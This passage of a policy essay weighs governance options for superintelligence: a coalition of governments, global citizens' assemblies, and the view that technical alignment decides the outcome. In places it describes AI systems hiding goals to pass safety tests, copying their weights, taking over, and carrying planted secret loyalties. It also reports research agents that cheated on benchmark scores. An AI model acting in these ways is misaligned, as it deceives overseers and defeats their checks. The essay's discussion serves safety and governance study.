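MacAskill and Hadshar also argue for limiting the coalition by counting representation in orders of magnitude: going from one ruler to a hundred million people adds eight, but going from there to all humanity adds only one or two. Treating these steps as a measure of value assumes that the value of representing n people grows with log₁₀ n, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same. If each person counts equally, value grows with n instead. The table compares the two measures, taking representation of all eight billion people as 100%. The "likely members" are the eight countries listed in the note as most likely to join: the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

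| Who is represented | Number of people | Value if it grows with the logarithm | Value if each person counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1 | 0% | almost 0% |
| A ruling elite | 10,000 | 40% | almost 0% |
| The United States | 340 million | 86% | 4% |
| The eight likely members | 750 million | 90% | 9% |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 100% | 100% |

Few people would agree that an oligarchy of ten thousand achieves 40% of what representation can offer. The logarithm also gives little reason to prefer a coalition to the United States alone, since seven allies add only four percentage points. The case for sharing control among several governments therefore has to rest on preventing autocracy.

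Still, adding more people may well bring diminishing benefits from moral diversity. MacAskill and Hadshar value diversity because it makes compromise between outlooks possible and ensures that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful. If one person in ten is thoughtful enough, a random group of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. How widely the members are drawn would then matter far more than how many people they represent. A thousand people chosen at random from the whole world would almost certainly include someone with any outlook that 1% of humanity shares, while the populations of eight rich countries might contain very few people with some outlooks that are common elsewhere.

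### What the survey can support

MacAskill and Hadshar also suggest that including every country might increase the risk of authoritarianism. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. They report that only 31% approved in the likely member countries.

The figures come from a spring 2023 Pew Research Center survey. Pew asked respondents whether it would be good to have a leader who can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts, and separately whether military rule would be good. Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives the share who approved of at least one. The median across all 24 countries is 31%, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. Pew does not report a figure of 64%.

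*Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024) gives country results that show where the 64% might come from. On average, 29% of people in a country approved of a strong leader and 25% approved of military rule. Even if nobody had approved of both, the average share approving of at least one could not exceed 54%. So 64% is possible only if populous countries count for more, and India has about four in ten of the people in the countries surveyed. The 31% for the likely members is plausible, since their combined average must lie between 24% and 36%. It happens to match Pew's median for all 24 countries.

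The contrast depends largely on how much weight India gets. Weighting by population makes sense for a world government with one vote per person, but MacAskill and Hadshar reject that system for their own coalition. If each country had one vote, the median of 31% would be a better guide, and most of the contrast would disappear.

It is also unclear how much people meant by their answers. In India, 79% approved of representative democracy and 72% of military rule, so at least half the respondents approved of both. When Pew asked people how to improve their democracy, hardly anyone proposed replacing it. The share was highest in Greece, Israel and Spain, at only 1%. Good Authority's *Autocracy or democracy?* concludes that many people do not see the two systems as opposites. It describes an experiment in which people became less ambivalent after reading about the weak parliaments, missing independent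 courts and limited civil liberties of autocratic governments. But it also warns that such ambivalence gives would-be autocrats some opportunity.

The countries on the list do not do better in the survey either. Support for a strong leader is 31% in Britain, 33% in Japan and 35% in South Korea, which are on the list, but only 12% in France and 5% in Sweden, which are not. The survey did not cover China, although much of the point of a democratic coalition is to exclude authoritarian governments.

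People might also want something different from a world government than from their own. In Ghassim and Pauli's *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, a survey experiment with more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, majorities rejected a world government only when its form was left open and each country counted equally. The Pew survey is reasonable evidence that attachment to checks on power varies between countries and is weaker than one might hope in several likely members of a global project, but it is poor evidence that such a project would be twice as exposed to autocracy.

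### Whether a joint project creates the danger it is meant to prevent

A joint project puts the most powerful technology in the world under one board and removes the competitors who might have resisted it. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge much of this objection, since they say a coalition is harder for outsiders to stop than a company or a single government. They also concede that government-led development might concentrate power, because governments face fewer checks than companies, and might raise the risk of losing control of AI if governments are worse at alignment.

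A reader of their post objects that democracies have never faced a situation in which elected officials could seize so much power so quickly. He would rather train AI across many small computers with many owners. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) makes a related case for pluralism. It argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but never at centralisation, which has no domestic downside for an authoritarian government. A democracy that centralises AI therefore gives up pluralism, an advantage that its authoritarian competitor cannot copy without losing control.

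The objection depends on how much a coalition changes two probabilities, the chance that a project comes to dominate the world and the chance that its dominance then turns autocratic. Multiplying them gives the overall risk of autocracy. A coalition raises the first and is meant to lower the second. If it doubles the chance of dominance, it has to more than halve the chance that dominance turns autocratic to reduce the overall risk. A drop from 20% under one government to 5% under four would be enough. If one member could seize the data centres by itself, the second probability would stay at 20%, and the coalition would have doubled the overall risk.

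Defenders can reply that a fast intelligence explosion would concentrate power anyway. Competition between companies protects people only until one company pulls far ahead, and then a board controlled by several governments is better than one that answers to a single person. If progress is slow, this reply fails because rival projects can keep checking one another, and Forethought's earlier judgement against merging Western projects looks sound. But governments would have to set up a joint project before they knew whether progress would be fast or slow.

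Spreading AI widely has its own problems. The *Bulletin* article accepts that it would be irresponsible to give unverified strangers capabilities that would help them make a pathogen. A network of small computers would also have to keep pace with the largest data centres. Otherwise, someone would have to restrain those data centres, which would again require a powerful authority.

A more promising reply is to divide power within the project. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (January 2026), Andy Hall cites Polybius, who attributed the Roman Republic's stability to the ability of the consuls, senate and popular assemblies to block one another. The constitutions that AI companies write for their models have no such separation of powers, and no outside body enforces them. A joint project would have the same weakness if its board could rewrite the alignment target at will, even with more governments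 involved.

The political theorist Daniel Deudney developed this tradition into a theory of security in *Bounding Power*. In a review, Inoguchi (2008) calls the book a masterly contribution to the revival of classical political theory. Deudney holds that people are in danger both under anarchy, where nothing restrains rivals from attacking each other, and under hierarchy, where nothing restrains the ruler. Republics try to escape both through mutual restraint. Before the Civil War, for example, the American states gave up fighting one another without submitting to an all-powerful central government. Deudney and Singh would bound the power of AI in the same way, through republican constitutionalism.

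For a joint project, that would mean dividing operational control as well as votes. One body could run the data centres, another hold the model weights, and a third approve changes to the alignment target, with each answerable to different governments. Expanding the system's powers could require all three to agree, while any one could shut it down. But a single government could then stop the project for selfish reasons, perhaps during an emergency when others depended on it.

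These checks work only if the people who operate them understand what they are checking. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, points out that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. He finds no solution yet for preventing domination when the gap in ability is permanent. He is writing about authority held by a superintelligence itself, but officials who supervise one for their governments would face a similar gap. They might not notice if a colleague had given it a secret loyalty. They could use other AI systems to look for such a loyalty, if the same colleague had not trained those too.

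## The case for decisions by the public

Dividing control of a superintelligence among several governments would make it harder for any one of them to seize power, but a few officials would still decide how much risk everyone else faces. Some writers want ordinary people to decide that instead. They give three independent arguments: people who bear a risk have a right to decide how large it should be, a varied group notices things experts miss, and people chosen by lot have no donors or shareholders to please.

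### Legitimacy, knowledge and independence

Sam Altman said in an interview published in October 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Austin is almost as critical of American officials, who made two decisions about AI companies in September 2026 without Congress. First, the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that let them meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The next morning, the Federal Trade Commission revealed that it was investigating several of those companies.

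Legitimacy can also affect safety, because people who stand to gain less from a gamble have less reason to take it. Suppose someone values a safe superintelligence at b and counts a disaster as a loss of l. A risk p of disaster is worth taking if (1 − p)b > pl, so the highest acceptable risk is b/(b + l). A founder with as much to gain as to lose would accept a risk of up to 50%. Someone with the same potential loss but a tenth of the gain would accept no more than about 9%. The argument depends on founders gaining more than the public, but a seriously ill person who hopes for a cure might accept more risk than a founder who is already rich.

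The argument from knowledge is that a bus driver or a nurse may foresee harms that AI engineers have never come across. The best-known related result in mathematics is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet. If each of 101 people independently has a 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority has about an 84% chance of being right. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority's chance falls to about 16%. Adding people therefore helps only when each is more likely to be right than wrong. That is plausible for questions about which harms matter most, but much less so for whether a neural network is hiding its goals. The theorem also assumes that people judge independently, and those who hear the same briefing are not fully independent.

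Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, by Hélène Landemore and the democracy specialist Rich Wilson, argues that the public should help make decisions about AI because it is independent of the AI companies, which have a conflict of interest between profit and human welfare. Landemore and Wilson are responding to Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who has said he would rather let the current companies define reasonable limits on AI. They suggest that a global citizens' assembly should join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board.

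Choosing a council's members by lot removes the influence of donors and political careers, but someone still has to set the agenda and brief the members. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years and choose among "constitutions", documents setting out the values an AI model should follow. Experts from government and industry would prepare the members' three-month training, and some of the constitutions would come from the leading AI companies. Those companies could influence the council a good deal without contacting its members.

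### A global assembly to set the pace

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite many people at random, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, so that the members resemble the population in characteristics such as age and education. The members question experts, talk in small groups with a facilitator and agree on recommendations. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made such assemblies a permanent part of city government, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). People who give up their weekends to discuss AI probably care about it more than those who ignore the invitation, and the second lottery can hardly correct for this.

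Landemore and Tang want an independent assembly that represents humanity's diversity to be the trusted witness in their stag hunt. If the assembly, rather than the companies, set the risk thresholds that outside evaluators apply, neither Washington nor Beijing could easily dismiss those thresholds as its rival's work.

A month earlier, in August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* described how a broader process might write a global constitution for AI. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and never do. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so a draft could be ready within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft in online groups. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global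 assembly convened by the United Nations. That assembly could ratify, amend or replace the text.

The quick version comes first because time may be short. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had earlier called for a global assembly alongside local ones, and Landemore would still prefer to start with people meeting in person. But if superintelligence came early, the quick version would at least have produced a draft.

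That quick version weakens the argument from independence, because the companies would be running a consultation about limits on themselves. Their models also have biases. Landemore cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading models with survey data from 88 countries, in which the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Several models could check one another's drafts, but Landemore accepts that a few companies would still control them all.

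No court could enforce the finished constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence as governments and campaigners invoked it, but that took decades, and the leading AI developers are only months apart. States that refused to take part would lose diplomatic credibility, a place in joint safety research and preferential access to chips. Landemore thinks the United States would not want to risk this. But the United States, whose pace of AI development matters most, has less to fear from exclusion than almost any other country because it is home to most of the leading developers and much of the chip industry.

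### The Global AI Assembly

One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* calls for the public to have more formal power. The organisation, co-founded by the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein, starts by asking whose objectives an AI system should serve, a question that even perfect alignment leaves open. It says AI currently serves whoever pays, mostly businesses, armed forces, advertisers and consumers with money to spend.

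Its proposed Global AI Assembly has two main parts. Citizens' assemblies, supported by other forms of participation, would set goals and red lines by deciding which risks are unacceptable, which safeguards are compulsory and what companies must disclose. A technical body of experts, accountable to the assemblies, would turn these decisions into enforceable standards. The assemblies would not approve individual military operations, and towns would still decide whether to accept a data centre.

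Turning a goal into a standard involves a lot of discretion. Suppose an assembly decided that nobody may build a system with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping human control. The technical body would have to decide how to estimate that chance, which tests count and what to do when experts disagree. Nobody can currently estimate it that precisely, so the experts' choices could matter more than the number the citizens picked. The assembly could demand explanations and send a standard back only if it were still meeting.

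One Project models its institution on the International Atomic Energy Agency, although that agency answers to its member states and has no citizens' assembly. Existing governments would do most of the enforcing, through controls on chips, regulation, taxes and conditions on any bailout. China would not have to join, because One Project thinks it is enough for the democracies that control the chip supply chain to coordinate. This makes the plan easier to start, but American companies could still object that China would not follow the rules.

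The plan also calls for the public to own governing stakes in large AI companies and receive a share of the wealth that AI creates. That might be fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from independence, because the public would then profit from faster development. In the earlier example, someone who gained a tenth as much from success as they would lose in a disaster accepted a risk of up to 9%. If a dividend raised that gain to half of the potential loss, they would accept a risk of up to 33%. Public ownership might therefore make the public less cautious.

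### What public deliberation has changed

The best-known experiment is Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public participation in decisions about technology, collected principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans. They trained a model on those principles and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own. Landemore reports that the public's version gave less biased answers in some areas. This gives some support to the argument from knowledge, since it suggests that public input need not make a model worse and can improve it in places. But bias is a very different problem from loss of control, and the participants all came from one country. Anthropic was also free to ignore the result. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, which a small internal team had written with help from the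 model and a few outside experts.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to test ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported, and One Project notes that the programme's results never became binding.

One of the resulting reports, vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, shows how much measured agreement can vary. In an exercise to set a global agenda, 307 of 389 statements (79%) won the support of at least 70% of participants. When a group of young people discussed cultural differences in AI, only two of 51 statements reached that level. Consensus is probably easier to find on broad priorities than on the disputes an assembly would have to settle.

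Taiwan has gone further than most countries in involving the public in decisions about AI. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do about fraudulent advertisements made with AI. Tang says it then selected 447 people to match the population, and they deliberated online in groups of about ten. An AI system showed transcripts, encouraged quiet members to speak and cut interruptions short, but took no part in decisions. Each group put forward only proposals that all its members could live with. According to Tang, Taiwan now holds such assemblies for every category of AI risk and invites people harmed by AI systems.

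Tang sees it as a strength that the tables filter out the most drastic proposals. For superintelligence this could be a weakness, because the right policy may be drastic. If 80% of people favoured a ban and the other 20% could not live with one, about 89% of randomly chosen tables of ten would include at least one objector, and the ban would fail at those tables.

None of the exercises in this table bound the body that received the results.

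| Exercise | Who took part | Who decided what to do with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Meta |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams | OpenAI |
| Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent advertisements, 2024 | 447 people | Taiwan's government and legislature |
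| Anthropic's interviews by AI, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries | Anthropic |
| European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, 2026 | About 150 EU citizens | European Commission |

The two most recent examples are only loosely comparable with an assembly on AI. Anthropic's users answered an AI interviewer and never met one another. The European panel discussed technology as one subject among several, and its 23 recommendations will inform the Commission's work, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). Internationally, the channel for such advice is still a proposal. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting community assemblies to the United Nations' talks on AI through "docking points".

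Assemblies on other subjects have sometimes had large effects. In Ireland, assemblies on marriage equality and abortion recommended changes to the law, which led to national referendums where voters made the changes binding. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, cites a count of almost 600 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development up to November 2021, and Democracy Without Borders cites a later figure of up to 800. These totals show that governments often convene assemblies, but not how often they act on the recommendations.

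France's climate convention brought together 150 people for seven weekends and produced 149 proposals. One Project calls the proposals binding, but the government and parliament decided what to do with them. According to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which favours government by lot, more than 60% are now in force, though any such figure depends on whether weakened versions count. The Irish model could probably work for a national decision on whether to permit superintelligence. It has no global equivalent, because there is no global electorate and no global law for it to change.

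### Objections, and a narrower task

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates what existing institutions do, and uses up resources in ways that create injustices. He also thinks it has moral blind spots of its own and is the wrong remedy for the injustices behind the call. He would rather make existing government institutions more democratic.

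Himmelreich's doubt about legitimacy is more convincing for ordinary software than for superintelligence, since nobody can opt out of a disaster that affects everyone. But this shows only that somebody answerable to the public should decide, and an elected legislature would qualify. Austin could answer the charge of duplication by pointing out that Congress has left a gap. But an assembly needs a legislature to act on its advice, so it may achieve least on the issues that legislators have neglected most. Assemblies seem most useful when politicians are willing to act but stuck, as Irish politicians had been for decades.

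The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions how much attention scholars give to temporary assemblies chosen by lot, and proposes studying lasting publics instead. Parties, trade unions and protest movements can punish a government that ignores them, which an assembly that disbands after a few weekends cannot do.

A public with real power might also use it to race, though American polls offer some reassurance. In the five national surveys from 2026 that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and no more than 8% wanted it to go faster. Support for slowing down was weakest among Republicans in a CBS News poll, at 41%. Austin cites a finding that 86% of Americans would support independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

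However, none of the five questions mentioned the race with China, and the answers varied with the wording. Quinnipiac University asked about slowing or stopping until safety could be evaluated, and 77% agreed. When CBS News asked about speed a week earlier without that condition, the figure was 55%. Voters who considered a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster would accept a very high risk to prevent it, as a government in the race model would. If a well-briefed assembly reached the same view, its decision would be legitimate but dangerous.

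One good reason to prefer a global assembly to a national one is that most of its members would have every reason to fear a disaster but less reason to care which superpower wins the race to superintelligence. China and the United States together have a little over a fifth of the world's population, so if seats matched population, nearly four in five members would come from countries that cannot win. That makeup is also why neither superpower is likely to give such an assembly a veto.

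Future people would have no seats in an assembly, and they have less to lose from delay than the living do. A ten-year delay could deprive a sick or elderly person of any chance of a cure that AI might discover. It would hardly affect people born in 2200, but extinction before then would prevent them from being born. Even a perfectly representative assembly of living people might therefore accept more risk than future generations would want. Companies and parliaments have the same bias, though, and an assembly could at least ask some of its members to argue for future generations.

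The remaining difficulties are technical knowledge and speed. One Project says that an assembly can produce policy in weeks, but the European panel deliberated for three months. In a fast intelligence explosion, the systems its members were discussing would have been replaced long before they finished.

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) addresses both difficulties by giving assemblies a smaller role. They would decide in advance what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Experts would diagnose technical incidents, because diagnosis must be quick, requires specialist knowledge and sometimes depends on information that is dangerous to share. Officials would respond to emergencies within limits that an assembly had set beforehand.

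An assembly on superintelligence might rule that a company must halt training if its system tries to copy its own weights, and name the official who can order the halt. It could take three months to decide this if it started early enough. This mostly answers the complaint that the public lacks expertise, since nobody needs to understand a neural network to say what chance of catastrophe is tolerable. Himmelreich would also have less to object to, because officials and agencies would still do most of the governing.

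Rules written in advance may not fit an intelligence explosion that nobody foresaw, and experts would still have to judge when a system had broken them. Retrospective review has a more basic weakness, because it can correct an institution only after an accident that leaves humans in charge. After a loss of control, people would have only the limits set beforehand, and those protect them only if engineers can detect that a superintelligence is breaking them and can still stop it.

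## The case that technical alignment decides the outcome

Whether engineers could detect and stop such a system is a technical question, and some writers think the answer matters far more than any choice of institution. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for about two decades. In the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they mean "anyone" literally. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay they both reviewed, applies the warning to companies, armies, democracies and dictatorships. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could aim a superintelligence built with today's methods the way an owner can aim an ordinary weapon, so the government that built it would be as helpless as everyone else.

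On this view, it is too early to argue about who should control a superintelligence, because no one yet knows how to control one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) compared arguing about a superintelligence's goals to planning the victory party before the revolution. Until someone solves the technical problem, he wrote, the designers' intentions do not affect what happens.

### Why the controls may not exist

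MIRI divides alignment into outer alignment, choosing the right goal for a system, and inner alignment, getting the system to adopt that goal. Proposals for boards and assemblies mostly concern outer alignment. MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near solving inner alignment, because they design the training process rather than the resulting network, and training can reward only behaviour they can observe. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste helped our ancestors find nutritious food, but it now leads many of us to eat junk food. A system's goals could diverge from its developers' intentions in the same way.

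A system with the wrong goal could behave well until it was strong enough to take over, so developers might learn that their method had failed only when they could no longer correct it. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because engineers had not foreseen everything it would meet on arrival. The book argues that controlling a superintelligence would be harder, because rocket scientists at least have precise methods for reaching unfamiliar places. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

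Readers of *The Problem* disputed this in comments. One objected that a difference between the test and the real situation does not show that a method will fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The same side argued that if progress is gradual, developers will have some years to study and use AI of roughly human ability, and estimated that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender of the essay replied by comparing the situation to a city raising a dragon. Even if the dragon takes ten years to grow, its keepers have to be right about it the first time it is strong enough to burn the city.

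The defender then supposed that two dozen conditions change once a system is able to take over, and that researchers have seen signs of twelve in weaker systems and foreseen another six. That leaves six surprises. If each independently has a 5% chance of defeating the safeguards, the safeguards have about a 74% chance of holding. If each has a 20% chance, that falls to about 26%. Both sides can therefore agree that there will be surprises and still disagree about the odds of surviving them.

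### What a vote can and cannot do

A training method that instils the wrong goal will do so whether the people in charge are one company's directors, several governments or a citizens' assembly, just as a parliament's vote cannot make a badly designed bridge stand. Legitimacy is therefore no substitute for engineering. But somebody still has to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether a method is good enough to rely on.

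Suppose a proposed method has a 20% chance of working. A working method passes a safety test 95% of the time, but a faulty one passes 30% of the time because the system hides its goal. After a pass, the chance that the method works is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.24), or about 44%. Passing a second, independent test would raise it to about 71%, leaving a 29% risk. The founder in the earlier example, who accepted risks of up to 50%, would now go ahead, while a member of the public who accepted no more than 9% would ask for more tests. What happens therefore depends on who decides, even though the method is the same. Further tests may also add less than this calculation implies, since a system that fools one test will probably fool a similar one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of its leading models, was updated six days after publication with a related caution that not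 having observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Institutions also affect whether anyone finds a working method, because they control the time and money for research. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to align superintelligence and conceded that its existing techniques would not be enough. According to MIRI, the company disbanded the team ten months later, after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said that OpenAI had badly under-resourced it. A decision inside one company ended the attempt, though the problem may have been too hard for any team.

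Companies also largely control what outsiders learn. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, archived copies of its announcement first listed a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. A later copy listed 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI, which also lowered the figure for the previous model, said its corrections gave the best estimate of how the publicly available model performed. That may well be true, but readers had to take the company's word for both numbers, and an error in a test for hidden goals would matter much more.

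MIRI itself says the difficulty is partly organisational. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, because few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and those promoting a proposal have strong incentives to deceive regulators and themselves. The programme would need leaders who answer only to experts prepared to reject every proposal they receive. Such an arrangement would be hard to design and close to the opposite of democratic control.

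### The two-factor example

Those who put alignment first also argue that a working method would help under any institution, whereas an institution helps only if somebody finds a method. Suppose researchers have a 20% chance of finding a working method in time, and the leading developer has a 50% chance of using it. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding a loss of control is 10%. Perfect institutions, which would ensure that the developer used the method, would raise that chance to only 20%, while a guaranteed method would raise it to 50%.

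This favours alignment research less than it seems to, because no amount of effort guarantees a working method, and a method protects nobody if the leading developer doesn't use it. Effort should go to whichever factor it can raise by the larger proportion, which need not be the smaller factor. Suppose the same effort could raise either a from 0.2 to 0.25 or b from 0.5 to 0.75. Raising a by a quarter would increase the chance of safety from 10% to 12.5%, while raising b by half would increase it to 15%.

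In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) doubts that better alignment methods help at all under present institutions. One such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, which helped start the current AI race. Militaries and criminals can adapt the same techniques for their own purposes or remove the safeguards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety", which companies will pay for because it improves their products. He thinks the world has too little of the safety that nobody can sell, especially governance that prevents dangerous technologies from spreading.

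Companies might have raced anyway with less controllable systems, so Nielsen's objection does not show that alignment research is harmful in general. It does show a weakness in the example, which assumes that a and b are independent. An institution that slows a race makes developers more likely to use a costly method and gives researchers longer to find one. If it raises b from 0.5 to 0.75 and a from 0.2 to 0.3, the chance of safety becomes 22.5%, rather than the 15% it would be if only b rose. A new technique might instead raise a from 0.2 to 0.25 but make AI so much more profitable that the race intensifies and b falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which would leave the chance of safety unchanged at 10%.

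Companies are also more likely to adopt a cheap method that improves their product than one that causes a long delay. So b should be the probability that the developer uses the method researchers actually find, and nobody can estimate that without knowing something about the method. Even if both factors were 100%, that would rule out only loss of control, not a seizure of power.

### Why the same priority leads to opposite policies

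The product a × b also assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence. A halt to development would prevent a loss of control for as long as it lasted, even if nobody had a working method. If h is the probability that a halt holds, the chance of safety becomes h + (1 − h)ab. The table uses invented figures to show how much a halt with a 20% chance of holding would raise a pessimist's and an optimist's estimates of the chance of safety.

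| | Method found (a) | Method used (b) | Chance of safety without a halt | Chance of safety with an attempted halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 22% |
| Optimist | 90% | 90% | 81% | 85% |

For the pessimist, even an unlikely halt is far better than any other option. The optimist gains four percentage points from a halt, and might reasonably give them up for earlier cures and greater wealth.

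MIRI takes the pessimistic side. It wants governments to build an "off switch", the ability to shut down advanced AI projects everywhere, and says oversight by the United States and a few close allies would not be enough. It thinks alignment research could easily take several generations. MIRI does not oppose superintelligence itself. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer might bring abundance on a scale otherwise impossible. But those who start from the view that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence end up needing an institution with worldwide reach before the technical problem is solved.

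Optimists expect AI to do much of the alignment research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers. Running at ten times human speed, they would complete 25,000 researcher-years of work in three months. If a company could assemble such a workforce and rely on it, it would have little need for a treaty or a new public body to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody can trust an AI with this task before solving alignment. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* argues that this is too hasty, because there are many possible kinds of AI, and people trust one another with some tasks and not with others.

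Opinions of individual companies also depend on how hard people think alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks very good to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its methods. In that case, safety mainly takes competence and concern for the future. If the problems are much harder than that, things look grim for everyone, including Anthropic.

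The case for new institutions is probably strongest if alignment is difficult but solvable with more time. Two more years of research would make little difference if alignment is either nearly impossible or easy. But if they would raise the chance of finding a method from 30% to 60%, an institution that secured the extra time could double the chance of safety. In the exchange about *The Problem*, the defender of MIRI's position conceded that if a couple of years of testing were enough, society might be able to get that time through measures less drastic than a worldwide shutdown, but he doubted it would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also considers alignment unsolved and expects extinction by default. Yet the good future he described to Rodriguez, which he gave odds of 25–30%, includes international agreements and a democratic choice of values for superintelligent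 systems.

### Where alignment stood in late 2026

The most encouraging recent result concerns failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten of these failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the model's original performance and perfect performance. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve.

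The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their leading methods also worked on benchmarks they had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. However, the humans could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

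More money would have made little difference here. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 that one researcher earned for eight hours. Access to models matters more. In an early test, an agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on around 2,400 examples, which brought its scores close to the released model's on the same ten failures. Anthropic could run that test because it had the unfinished model. A public laboratory with similar access could repeat it on every company's models and choose the failures itself. It would still face the study's main limit, which is that Chen and colleagues chose problems with measurable answers. They cite a warning that automated research is more dangerous where people cannot easily check the results, and a hidden plan to escape control is a problem of that kind.

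Much alignment research depends on judgement rather than scores. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Another human expert would agree an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the best model had used very little effort, so neither had given a considered opinion.

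No change of institution would have given the models better judgement. But the study also shows how often human experts disagree, which matters to any body choosing between methods. Agreement among the researchers rose from 53% before they discussed the proposals to 68% after they had talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues had set aside the less confident judgements. The 77% figure applies only to pairs with a wide gap in scores. A safety board could copy this procedure cheaply, although experts who agree can still be wrong. With more time, the board could also fund two promising proposals and see which worked.

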